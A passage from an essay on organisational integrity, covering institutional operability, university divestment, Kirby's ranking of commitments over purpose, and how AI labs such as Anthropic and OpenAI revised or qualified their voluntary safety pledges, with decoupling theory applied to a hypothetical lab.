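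With these corrections, the argument supports the conclusion that a declared value limits every function it covers and that no function may substantially undermine it. Its supporters usually draw a stronger conclusion. The more modest one depends on the idea that integrity means reliably living up to a declaration, rather than on the matching standard. If integrity requires reliability, an arrangement likely to cause a breach counts against a company before any breach happens.

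### Following a recipe and interpreting ideals

Even if a value should shape a function, someone has to decide what it requires there. Managers could write detailed instructions for each team, or the teams could work it out together. *Institutional Operability* (Bocchiola and Ceva, 2023) develops this contrast as two answers to what makes public institutions such as hospitals, schools and government agencies work.

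On the outward view, an institution's staff carry out instructions designed to achieve a purpose fixed in advance, like cooks in a French pastry kitchen who each carry out a step of a codified recipe. If something goes wrong, either someone broke the rules or the rules were badly designed. Managers can measure performance, compare it over time, and reward or penalise individuals.

On the inward view, staff put into practice the institution's raison d'être, the ideals and values that motivated people to found it and that regulate how it works. These ideals are open-textured, meaning that nobody can settle every application in advance, so staff must interpret them together, explain their choices to one another and correct course. Bocchiola and Ceva compare this to Italian home cooking. A parmigiana needs aubergine, since layers of pasta would make it a lasagne, but the cooks may fry or grill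 it, and they taste and adjust as they go.

Their example is a surgical clinic with a growing number of complaints from patients. A manager with an outward view would check whether the team had followed the safety procedures, while one with an inward view would also ask how the team members deal with one another. The surgeon should be ready to explain to the nurse why he used a different stitch from the one in the protocol, and the anaesthetist should explain why a patient needed lighter sedation even though it made the surgeon's work harder.

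Bocchiola and Ceva raise several objections to relying on the outward view alone. People disagree about what decent health care or good education is, so an institution's purpose may not be clear enough to translate into procedures. Circumstances also change, as they did in the COVID-19 pandemic, when no established procedure was available. Nepotism and political lobbying can damage an institution without anyone breaking a formal rule. Staff who see their job as following instructions may also stop taking responsibility for the result. On the inward view, staff share what Bocchiola and Ceva call interrelated responsibility. In an environmental agency, for instance, policymakers must respond to the scientists' data, and if policy and enforcement diverge, both teams must correct the problem.

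The inward view explains why Paine wanted more than compliance. No rulebook will list every way a salesperson might pressure a safety tester, so the sales team needs to understand what the company is trying to protect. The inward view also suggests how a value could shape every function without becoming every function's goal. The sales team would keep selling but would have to be able to justify its methods to the testers, and the testers would have to explain their delays to the sales team.

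Bocchiola and Ceva discuss two worries about the inward view. Staff may disagree about what the ideals require, and constant questioning may make the institution unstable. They reply that disagreement is part of any shared human activity, and that change requires some instability. This reply is reasonable for a public health agency facing a new disease. It works less well for a company under commercial pressure, because the people who reinterpret its values may have money at stake. A team allowed to adjust the meaning of "safe" could do so a little before every deadline, and outsiders who relied on the original meaning would not know.

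Bocchiola and Ceva don't think an institution must choose between the two views. Rule-following can suit simple organisations and routine tasks, and they suggest it may matter more in courts than in schools or hospitals. However, they think staff should never work on autopilot. They also leave open whether their account extends to private organisations. If it does, an AI lab could sensibly apply a published capability threshold exactly as written, since outsiders rely on its terms, and let staff interpret the broader value in functions where no such terms exist.

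### University endowments

An endowment is a fund that a university invests to pay for its work over the long term. Campaigners ask universities to divest, which means avoiding certain investments for moral or other non-financial reasons. Investing is very different from teaching and research, so this dispute is a hard test of whether a value must shape every function.

Gregory Mikkelson, a tenured philosophy professor at McGill University, resigned in January 2020, saying he could no longer work for an institution that professed a commitment to reducing its carbon footprint while it invested in fossil fuels. Robison-Greene (2020), in *University Divestment from Fossil Fuels*, defends his position. She argues that a university's mission includes preparing young people for a promising future, which climate change threatens. She adds that fossil fuel companies have deliberately obscured the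 facts about climate change, so supporting them is inconsistent with the pursuit of knowledge. In her view, a university that acts with integrity should not support campaigns of misinformation.

*University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that universities should invest solely according to financial risk and return and commit to that policy in advance.

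Part of their case comes from American law. A university may divest only if doing so fits its charitable purpose, which is almost always research and education, and if the effect on the portfolio is reasonable. Most of a large endowment also consists of gifts restricted to narrower purposes (80% at Harvard). The university holds each of these gifts as a trustee and must serve only that gift's purpose, so a mixed motive is a breach even if the university gains nothing. Since universities invest these gifts together, a divestment has to fit all of their purposes. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff doubt, for example, that placating undergraduate protesters would advance a gift for research on pancreatic cancer.

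Divestment also costs money. Most universities now invest through index funds and outside managers. Funds that exclude certain industries usually charge more and spread risk less widely. An extra 0.1% in annual fees on a $1 billion endowment comes to $1 million a year. Harvard held only about $1.6 billion of its $53.2 billion endowment directly in 2024, so it could not exclude an industry by selling a few shares.

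Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also argue that divestment almost never affects its target. They generously estimate that all American university endowments together hold $33 billion in fossil fuel investments, while investors traded an average of $516 billion of shares each day on American markets in 2023. If every university sold, other investors would buy, and any fall in the share price would be short-lived. A university that wants to help with climate change can do more through research or by replacing its own old power plants. Harvard took a similar approach during apartheid, when it declined to divest generally from South Africa and funded scholarships for Black South Africans and other academic initiatives.

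Their last main argument is about open inquiry. They quote the University of Chicago's Kalven Report of 1967, which describes a university as "the home and sponsor of critics" rather than the critic itself. Divesting on ethical grounds amounts to taking an official position, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to let scholars argue for any position. It also invites demands that the university can't meet consistently. Some universities list slavery or child labour as grounds for divestment, yet Schanzenbach and Sitkoff could find none that had clearly divested for those reasons.

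The two sides are partly using "shape" in different senses. In the goal sense, an endowment that invests for return already serves research and education, because it pays for them. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff could therefore accept that the university's purpose should shape its finance office, but they would deny that fighting climate change is that purpose.

The evidence also favours them in the non-undermining sense. If selling the shares would have no effect on oil companies, then keeping the shares does little to help those companies mislead the public or to obstruct the university's researchers. Higher fees, however, would reduce the money available for research. Robison-Greene reports the claim that fossil fuel investments are themselves financially risky, which could change this calculation. The University of California gave that reason in 2019 when it announced it would remove fossil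 fuels from a portfolio of more than $80 billion. But an investor who cared only about returns could act on the same reason, so it does not show that investments must fit a university's values.

Robison-Greene's best argument relies on the limit sense. A limit can apply even when breaking it wouldn't change the outcome. A doctor who refuses to take part in an execution doesn't have to show that it will fail without her. Similarly, a university might refuse to own shares in a company that spreads falsehoods, even if someone else would buy them. The figures on daily trading don't rebut this argument. The argument from open inquiry partly does, since a university that hosts every side of a debate should be slow to punish one of them. But deliberately hiding evidence is different from holding an unpopular opinion, and a university can object to such concealment without taking a position on energy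 policy.

The limit should require more of a university the more closely it controls an investment. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff concede most of this. They think the reputational case for divestment is strongest when a university directly owns something and has real control over it, because it is then in effect doing business. Harvard attracted heavy criticism from environmental and human rights groups when it directly owned forest land in Brazil. They also accept that if Greenpeace invested its endowment directly in a plant that processes whale blubber, one could plausibly call this a breach of its legal duty of loyalty. The case would be much weaker if Greenpeace held a tiny interest in the plant through a fund that tracks the whole market, since it would not have chosen that plant specifically.

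What a university has declared also matters. According to Mikkelson, McGill had professed a commitment to reducing its carbon footprint, which goes beyond research and education. Whether its investments broke that commitment depends on whether a "footprint" includes the emissions of companies in which it owns shares, and people use the word both ways. Critics can hold a university to less if it has promised only to teach and do research. If the law stops a university from applying a value to its endowment, the university should say so when it declares the value.

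Some universities announce that they have no "direct" investments in fossil fuels, when they have almost no direct investments in anything. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff call such statements disingenuous and want universities to explain to students how endowments work. Supporters of divestment can agree, because a misleading announcement violates a university's commitment to truth whether or not it divests.

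The dispute applies only partly to companies. An AI lab doesn't normally hold its money in hundreds of separate trusts, so its finance team has fewer legal reasons to ignore a declared value. The point about control applies better. A lab's bonus scheme resembles a directly owned asset, because the lab designs it, knows exactly what is in it and can change it easily.

### Wexcombe in each sense

The verdict on Wexcombe's early-release bonuses and its lobbying against compulsory audits depends on the sense.

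Wexcombe fails in the goal sense, because its sales staff work to sell and its policy team works to influence legislation. This is hardly a criticism, since a company that says safety has priority over revenue implies that it also pursues revenue. Nobody could reasonably read that as a promise that every department would work for safety alone.

In the limit sense, the sales staff pass as long as they don't push to release a doubtful model or promise a customer a date that leaves no time for testing. There is no evidence that they have done either. Whether the policy team passes depends on its reason for opposing the bill, as it did under the matching standard.

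The bonus scheme fails in the non-undermining sense because people who lose money when a test overruns will predictably press the testers to finish. The managers who designed the scheme may never have spoken to a tester, so limiting how they themselves deal with testers would not have prevented the problem. Wexcombe could reduce the pressure without giving up much, for instance by basing bonuses on sales in the twelve months after a release, whenever that happens.

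The lobbying is harder to judge. If the bill fails, Wexcombe's researchers can still test their models just as carefully, but they won't have an outside check that would have helped them resist the sales team. Wexcombe could make up for this by voluntarily hiring independent auditors and publishing their findings. Its policy team would then no longer be weakening the company's own safety work, although other labs might still go without audits. Wexcombe's declaration is about how it ranks safety and revenue in its own decisions, so it could fairly say that other labs' audits fall outside it. That would be harder to argue if Wexcombe also claimed that it exists to make powerful AI safe.

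Unless Wexcombe hires those auditors, the lobbying probably fails in the non-undermining sense too. The researchers have still kept to the published threshold every time. But Wexcombe lacks coherence-integrity, because the way it pays its staff and its opposition to outside checks make it harder for the researchers to do so next time.

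## When a commitment conflicts with the mission

Suppose one of Wexcombe's models crosses the published threshold, and the company becomes convinced that releasing it at once would help hospitals and banks find flaws in their systems before attackers do. The promised safeguards are months away, so Wexcombe must choose between keeping its commitment and doing what it believes its mission requires.

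People who put promises first think the company should hold the model back. Kirby makes the most developed argument for this, because he ranks an organisation's obligations and gives reasons for the ranking. He had government bodies in mind, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to a company.

### Kirby's definition

Kirby defines integrity in a public institution as the institution's robust disposition to pursue its purpose efficiently, within the constraints of legitimacy and consistently with its commitments.

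Kirby asks for efficient pursuit of the purpose, not success, partly because other public purposes could use any money the institution wastes.

Legitimacy limits what the institution may do to pursue its mission. An institution is legitimate if it has the right to change other people's rights and duties in some area, or if it draws its powers from a body that has that right. A public library makes few rules, but it spends money that a local authority was entitled to raise, so it acts legitimately as long as it stays within the powers the authority gave it. Legal permission is not always enough, since torture would arguably be illegitimate even if a law permitted it.

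The clause about commitments covers what an institution owes to particular people. It may have promised a community a new road, agreed to keep citizens' data secure or signed contracts with suppliers and staff. Kirby faults Brock, and Buchanan and Keohane, for tying an institution's trustworthiness only to its purpose and to something like legitimacy. A ministry could do well on both and still break its commitments, for example by paying its suppliers late.

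Finally, the disposition must be robust, so that people can rely on it in bad times as well as good. The Blavatnik School of Government's *‘Public Institutional Integrity’ Defined*, a short statement of the same view, compares an institution to a building, whose structural integrity depends on how easily it would collapse, not on whether it is standing. An institution that is vulnerable to conflicts of interest therefore lacks integrity even if none exists yet. Audits, transparency rules and limits on discretion are ways of making an institution more robust, and Kirby values them only as far as they succeed. Too much accountability can make staff too cautious to say in public what they think, and the institution would then do better with less of it.

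### Why an organisation needs a purpose when a person does not

A person can have integrity without any overall purpose. Some people of great integrity, such as committed artists, organise their lives around one aim, but others do what pleases them from day to day while keeping to consistent moral commitments in how they live and treat people. Kirby thinks an organisation cannot have integrity without an overall purpose.

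He rejects Selznick's explanation that an institution gets its identity from its purpose. That would require each institution to have one true purpose, when most purposes are vague and disputed. It would also mean an institution could never change its purpose without losing its integrity.

Kirby argues that only a common purpose can robustly settle disputes among an organisation's members. He accepts that an organisation without one might stay coherent in theory, but he thinks it would not do so under pressure.

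"Only" is probably too strong. A company could also settle disputes with a fixed ranking of its values, or by deferring to the chief executive. But a ranking covers only the conflicts that someone foresaw, and chief executives leave. A purpose is likely to last longer than either, so it is very useful to an organisation, though not strictly necessary.

Kirby allows that an institution can change its purpose without losing its integrity, provided it follows its own procedures and keeps its commitments to other people. Adopting a new mission therefore doesn't release it from its promises.

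### The order of priority

On Kirby's account, a conflict between a commitment and an institution's purpose is already a failure, because the institution can't be true to both. An institution with high integrity mostly avoids such conflicts by checking what it promises. For cases where it didn't check, Kirby ranks legitimacy above commitments, and commitments to others above purpose.

Legitimacy comes first because a promise cannot give an institution powers it doesn't have. If a ministry promises a contractor a licence it has no authority to grant, it must refuse the licence.

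Kirby gives three reasons for putting commitments before purpose. The institution was responsible for making sure that its promises fitted its purpose, and outsiders usually lacked the information and power to check. The institution can't reasonably expect outsiders to bear the consequences of its mistake. It can also generally bear those consequences more easily, and more justly, than they can.

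For example, a health agency might promise a town a clinic and then find that the same money would save more lives elsewhere. By then, the town has closed its old surgery. If the agency follows Kirby's order, it builds the clinic and does less for its wider purpose.

The example also shows a weakness in the reason about cost. The agency has nothing of its own to give up, so patients in other towns bear the loss. The reason works better when an institution can bear the loss from its own mistake than when keeping the promise harms people who had no part in it.

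Kirby mentions exceptions only in a note. He says that principled ones exist, "possibly" including a case in which keeping the commitment would do structural damage to the nation. He doesn't say how grave the damage must be or who should judge it.

An organisation's internal rules need different treatment. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, an institution damages its integrity both by breaking its own rules to pursue its purpose and by keeping rules that no longer serve that purpose. It therefore needs a way to update its rules. Changing an internal rule is fairly harmless as long as nobody outside the organisation has planned around it. A frontier safety framework is hard to classify because it tells a lab's staff what to do and reassures the public. Outsiders may therefore see a revision as the withdrawal of a promise, even if the lab's managers think they are only updating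 an old rule.

### Whether companies have a duty to be trustworthy

Kirby expects a company's integrity to have the same structure as a public body's. For a company, the obvious substitutes for the right to rule are the law and other people's basic rights. A lab that had promised a customer early access to a model would have to break that promise if the law forbade the release.

In *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?*, Kirby, Kirton and Crean (2018) examine what companies owe the people who rely on them. Unlike an aspiration, aim or prediction, a commitment gives a company a reason to act that overrides later reasons such as profit. If the company fails the people it owes the commitment to, they can demand a remedy or at least an apology.

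A company can also commit itself without using the word "promise". Suppose a property manager leads a tenant to expect lower rent during building work, and the tenant spends the savings. In common law systems, a court may then stop the manager from claiming the full rent. By the same reasoning, a blog post can morally commit a lab if the lab knows that readers are reasonably relying on the post and does not correct them.

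Kirby and colleagues accept that a company can sometimes break a commitment and remain trustworthy, for example if it acted in self-defence or was given false information. A conflict with another commitment rarely justifies breaking one, because part of making a promise is ensuring that one can keep it. They describe how the asset manager BlackRock told its shareholders that it would use its influence to make companies greener. It also had commitments to those companies, whose directors wanted it to vote against environmental measures. A lab that promises rapid growth to investors and caution to the public creates a similar problem for itself.

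Kirby and colleagues hold that it is always unjust to break a commitment without a justification or an excuse, but they deny that companies have a general duty to be trustworthy. Being robustly reliable costs money, since a company must pay for oversight, training and spare capacity. In a fair market, a well-informed customer can choose a cheaper supplier and knowingly accept the risk that it will be less reliable, as many passengers do when they fly with a budget airline.

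The denial applies only to fair markets, and Kirby and colleagues list five conditions that do create a duty to be trustworthy.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Market power | A train company with no competitor on its route saves money by neglecting punctuality |
| Subordination | A company can control someone by threatening to break a commitment |
| Absence of choice | A nursing home looks after residents with dementia, who could not have agreed to the risk |
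| Systemic trust | Parents stop trusting all baby milk because one producer was dishonest |
| Political power | A company can influence the officials who regulate it |

A hospital that criminals might attack with Wexcombe's model never chose to deal with Wexcombe. In Kirby and colleagues' account, such third parties have no automatic right to expect an organisation to be trustworthy, but governments may demand extra reliability where a breach could cause death or serious injury.

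However, they define third parties as people to whom the company has made no specific commitment. If Wexcombe published its threshold to reassure people its models could harm, the hospital no longer fits that definition. It is closer to an involuntary stakeholder, someone who didn't choose the relationship but whose interests the company has undertaken to consider. Kirby and colleagues think a company must be trustworthy towards such people. The comparison is imperfect because their main example is a contractor that runs a town's services and so has legitimate control over the residents' interests. Concerns about systemic trust and political power apply to labs more directly. If one lab's framework proves worthless, legislators have reason to doubt the others. Labs also lobby over the rules that would replace voluntary frameworks.

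In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, the philosopher Katherine Hawley argues that when we deal with groups, we probably need only the idea of reliability, not trustworthiness. Trusting a person differs from merely relying on something because a person can betray us. We rely on a tent to keep us dry, but we don't feel betrayed if it leaks. If a company issues a misleading report, we can resent the people who produced it, even if we don't know their names. The report itself is like a reading from a complex machine, for which we hold the designers and operators responsible.

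Even if Hawley is right, Kirby's order still holds, because his reasons concern who could have checked a promise and who should bear the consequences of a mistake. Her argument is also weaker for companies than for public bodies. She says we need the idea of trustworthiness for individuals because they have no general obligation to be reliable, and the word marks the respects in which they do have one, whereas we can simply require public institutions to be reliable in whatever matters to us. A private lab is more like an individual, because its commitments define much of what it owes. Talking only about reliability also hides the difference between a lab that fails to keep a sincere promise and one that makes commitments it has no intention of keeping, which Kirby calls "institutional duplicity". Hawley does not regard her arguments as conclusive.

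### Four ways to change a promise

An organisation that no longer wants to keep a promise has several options, and they affect the people who relied on that promise very differently. For each row of the table, we assume that Wexcombe's policy contained the terms described.

| Change | What Wexcombe does | What outsiders could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the promise | Releases a model above the threshold without the safeguards | Nothing that would have warned them |
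| Revising it by an announced procedure | Publishes a new threshold and waits the ninety days its policy requires | That the threshold could change, and how much notice they would get |
| Invoking an escape clause | Releases the model because the policy always allowed this once a rival had released an equally capable one | When the threshold would not apply |
| Rewriting it just before it would bind | Raises the threshold a week before the test results are due | That the policy could change, but not that it would give way when they needed it |

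A company can break a promise deliberately or through neglect. Kirby and colleagues give Ford's Pinto as a deliberate case. Ford knew that the fuel tank often ruptured in rear-end collisions, and it sold the car after calculating that the benefit outweighed the expected cost of lawsuits. In the LIBOR scandal, bank employees colluded with traders who would profit from false interest rates. Their managers didn't decide to report false rates, but they had designed the system of internal checks under which it happened. Wexcombe's early-release bonuses could lead to a similar breach through neglect.

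The person you made a promise to can normally release you from it, so the town could tell the health agency to forget about the clinic, but nobody can release a lab from a promise to the whole public. The nearest substitute for consent is an announced procedure for revising the promise, because people who rely on it then know the terms on which it may change. The procedure also has to give them enough notice to respond. An engineer who joined a lab because of its safety policy might need three months to find another job, and a legislature that chose not to regulate would need much longer.

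An escape clause weakens a promise from the start, but it does so openly, so outsiders can decide how far to rely on what remains.

A late rewrite can also be a proper revision if it follows the announced procedure. The objection is to its timing, because the company withdrew the promise in the very situation the public wanted it for. On Kirby's account, a company that does this was never robustly disposed to keep its commitment.

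A late change can be innocent, for example if testing shows that the threshold was measuring the wrong thing. Outsiders could better judge such a change if they knew whether the company had also tightened its rules when tests revealed an unexpected danger. They should be suspicious if every late discovery permits a release.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the policy worked. Anthropic defined levels of capability and the protections each one required, which it called AI Safety Levels. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

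PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic made this commitment explicit by writing the implication down, even though the word "implicitly" sounds cautious.

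Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new version replaced this rule with more flexible responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with industry-wide recommendations, followed by a safety roadmap and rules for publishing risk reports, some of which outsiders review. The notes on AI Safety Levels are now in an appendix, and another contains "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

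Anthropic gave two main reasons. It said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for, Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe. An executive told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

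Semafor's headline gives a less flattering purpose, which is to avoid slowing development. The article also quotes an Anthropic board member, who wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them sing. A pledge to pause likewise gives up flexibility that a lab expects it might misuse, so critics can fairly say that making the pledge flexible defeats the point. A defender could answer that Odysseus had no rivals, whereas a lab that pauses could fall behind its competitors.

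The news outlet Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The title was too strong as a prediction, since both OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some training later that year. But outsiders can't plan around a pause that a company is free to make but hasn't promised.

The change most closely fits revision by an announced procedure. According to GovAI, Anthropic had committed from the start to updating the policy regularly, and it published the new version with an explanation. The change would have been a breach only if Anthropic had already reached the point at which the old policy required it to stop. The company also replaced the rule itself rather than invoking an exception to it.

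As a revision, though, it gave people who had relied on the pledge very little protection. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so they had no time to adjust. A reader in 2023 would probably have taken "regularly update" to mean better tests and clearer thresholds, not the removal of the central promise. Anthropic's online list of past versions includes marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller revisions but not for version 3.0, where readers most needed one to see what had been removed.

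It is harder to say whether this was also a late rewrite. Anthropic's explanation suggests that it took the prospect of a pause seriously, because a pause it never expected to make would have done it no harm. But a company can also correct a promise years before it matters. To decide, outsiders would need to know how close Anthropic thought it was to the next level in early 2026, and how confident it was that the protections would be ready.

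Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in the 29 months before February 2026, and then five between 24 February and 8 July. Many of these revisions may be improvements, but frequent changes make it harder to rely on any particular version. The July version, 3.4, still has the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic calls the policy "our voluntary framework". The decision to publish it was voluntary, but that doesn't mean the company may drop the commitments in it whenever it likes, since nearly all promises are voluntary when people make them. Kirby and colleagues point out that keeping a promise nobody can enforce is better evidence of a company's character than keeping one that a court would have enforced.

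### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI dealt with the same problem by writing an exception in advance. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

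Anyone who read the framework knew that its promises depended partly on what other labs did, so OpenAI could use the clause without breaking its word if it honestly met the conditions. Outsiders can also verify a rival's public release more easily than a company's belief that it lacks a significant lead.

The clause still has two serious weaknesses. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the duty to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's sets no fixed minimum. If a careless developer released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, several labs with similar clauses could all reduce theirs to slightly above that level. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it becomes easier to satisfy as more dangerous systems become available to criminals, because a fourth system adds less risk than the first did.

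Since February 2026, Anthropic has also stated in its policy that some of its commitments depend on competitors. People who begin relying on the policy now can take that into account. Only people who relied on the earlier pledge, such as staff who joined because of it, have grounds to complain that the terms changed.

### The case for putting the mission first

Kirby's order, which puts commitments to others before purpose, counts against Anthropic's decision. Under that order, a company can't withdraw a pledge merely because keeping it would hinder its mission. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and could have written an exception for them, so it should bear the consequences of leaving one out. At the least, it could have given several months' notice and kept the old pledge for models already in training.

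A defender of mission-first reasoning has a good reply, which uses the weakness in Kirby's argument about cost. A lab that pauses loses money, but if Anthropic is right, pausing would also let careless developers take the lead, which would put the people the pledge was meant to protect in more danger. Those people would presumably release the company from its promise if they could. The defender can add that a catastrophe caused by a careless lab would surely count as structural damage to the nation, so even Kirby's exception might apply.

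A rule can also stop serving its purpose when circumstances change. Eriksen (2015), in *What is professional integrity?*, retells a story from the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes Sr. about explorers heading for the North Pole on ice that was drifting south. They would never have noticed the drift if they had looked only at the track in front of them. Similarly, a lab could follow its 2023 policy exactly while the rest of the industry made the policy useless.

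Eriksen thinks loyalty to a goal is only part of integrity. His example is Greg, a doctor based on the television series *House M.D.* Greg is a brilliant diagnostician who cares about finding the right treatment, not about money or fame, but he ignores confidentiality and patients' wishes whenever he believes there is some medical gain. He is completely faithful to the purpose of medicine as he sees it, yet patients can't rely on him, because they came to him trusting the public standards of his profession and he follows only his own judgement. For Eriksen, professional integrity also means being "good on the word of the practice". He thinks doctors must interpret what their public role requires, taking account of the expectations the profession has created, rather than follow rules blindly.

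A lab that abandons a pledge because it thinks doing so serves its mission is asking the public to trust it as Greg's patients must trust him. The public has less reason to do so, because Greg gains nothing from his decisions, while the lab can continue selling its products if it keeps training.

The mission-first reply also depends on a forecast. Anthropic said that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe. That depends on how far behind the careful labs are willing to fall, how much influence they have at the front, and whether a pause would persuade governments or rivals to act. Each lab can make the same forecast about the others, and if they all act on it, none will pause, even if they would all prefer a joint pause.

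This makes the argument a good one for conditional promises, such as an undertaking to pause if the other leading labs do, but a weaker one for withdrawing an unconditional promise that people have already relied on. The new fact Anthropic offered in 2026 was that the industry had not reached a consensus. That was a disappointment, but a company that makes an unconditional promise takes the risk that other companies won't act as it hopes. If the danger from a lone pause really is severe, it may still justify withdrawing the promise, but not without notice.

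Kirby and colleagues cite the view that if keeping a commitment would threaten a corporation's existence, it should campaign for wider measures that would make the commitment feasible. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This is consistent with its reasoning in February, because evaluators can find problems at one lab whatever its rivals do, whereas Anthropic believes slowing down helps only if others do too. Anthropic also had three years of experience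 with competitors when it made this commitment, so it could hardly cite their existence as a reason for dropping it later.

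## Hypocrisy, decoupling and aspirational statements

Sociologists who study organisations use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice. They argue that it can arise even when everyone involved is sincere. They use it to explain many of the mismatches between a company's conduct and its published values, which outsiders often attribute to lying.

When a company falls short of its stated commitments, the reason affects what outsiders should expect next. A company that lied may well lie again, while one that tried and failed might succeed with more money or a better test.

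### Rules that make an organisation look proper

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why modern organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures. Researchers had repeatedly found that staff broke the rules, that many decisions had no effect, and that inspections were too vague to control anything. These findings cast doubt on the usual theory that such structures help to coordinate complicated work.

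Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt the structures that people around them regard as proper. Laws, professional training, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence all influence which structures those are. They call the beliefs behind these structures "myths", because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not its work improves. Safety was one of their examples in 1977. Organisations added safety and pollution programmes once these had become public issues with their own laws and professions.

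But following such rules strictly can interfere with the work. A bus company may have to run a required route with hardly any passengers, and rules from different sources may contradict one another. An organisation that rejects the rules loses support, and one that openly admits its rules don't fit its work loses the legitimacy it wanted from them. Many organisations therefore keep the rules on paper and let staff work out informally how to get things done.

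Meyer and Rowan describe several signs of decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't look closely at it. Goals become vague, or refer to activity instead of results, as when hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them. Organisations eliminate data on performance, and inspections become ceremonial. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith and avoid checks that might show otherwise.

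They insist that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", because staff who have publicly committed themselves to an organisation work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. This is a good defence when informal effort achieves the rule's purpose, since a nurse who ignores a badly designed form may still give the patient the right drug. It is much weaker when the rule exists to guard against the staff's own misjudgement. If researchers skip a required safety test because they feel confident about a model, their good faith doesn't replace the test.

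Decoupling should be more common where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than a school leaver's education, and Meyer and Rowan group research and development units with schools. An AI lab resembles both a carmaker and a school, because customers can quickly find out whether a model writes useful code, but not whether the lab tested it properly for dangerous abilities. On this theory, a lab's practice is more likely to diverge from its safety policy than from its claims about usefulness.

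The theory also predicts that such organisations will try to minimise inspection, because an inspector could expose the gap. Wexcombe's lobbying against compulsory audits fits this prediction, but it is only weak evidence of decoupling, because a company with nothing to hide might also oppose a badly drafted bill.

The people who demand these policies may not be sincere either. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that policymakers often promote practices as rituals, without the serious expectations that decoupling theory usually assumes they have. If a minister and a lab both understand a safety pledge as a ritual, neither deceives the other. But a hospital that reads the pledge without knowing this may rely on what it says.

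Companies also respond to the same pressure in different ways. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed share repurchase programmes at large American corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The corporations were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and adopting a plan to buy back shares was one way to do so. Some carried out their plans, while others adopted them formally but left them largely symbolic.

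Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, found similar variety in 17 multinational corporations, using 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. Seventeen firms are too few to show how common each case is, but the study shows that outsiders can't infer a plan to deceive from the gap alone, and that outside pressure doesn't simply force decoupling on companies.

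### Talk, decisions and actions

The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson gives a different reason for these gaps. In his view, organisations have to satisfy people who want incompatible things, and they can satisfy some with what they say or decide and others with what they do. He calls this hypocrisy, but treats it as a normal and more or less inevitable way of handling conflict. *Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) sets out his view and criticises it.

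Suppose legislators want a lab to be cautious and investors want it to grow. The chief executive gives a speech about safety, the board approves a plan to double the testing team, and the lab spends the year's spare money on a new product. The lab has responded to the legislators with a speech and a plan, and to the investors with a product.

Brunsson also makes the stronger claim that "talk and decisions in one direction compensate for actions in the opposite direction". For instance, setting up a council for gender equality may reassure everyone that an organisation is dealing with the problem, which makes it easier to postpone action. If he is right, a lab's speeches about safety could make safe conduct less likely.

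Christensen and colleagues accept that this happens but reject it as a general model. It would imply that talk about responsibility works against responsible action, and it neglects what talk may lead to later. Brunsson allows that hypocrisy can be unstable, with talk gradually turning into action, but he thinks it is mostly stable.

Even if conflicting demands are inevitable, an organisation can be honest about which demands it hasn't met. The lab in the example could tell legislators that it has delayed the larger testing team for a year. It would lose some goodwill, which is why companies rarely volunteer such news. That loss doesn't excuse the speech.

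Brunsson's account also strengthens the case for looking at every function. A reviewer who compared only the lab's speech with the board's plan would find a perfect match. The budget contradicts both, but a reviewer applying the matching standard would find this only by checking the budget too.

### Policies that staff ignore, and policies that don't work

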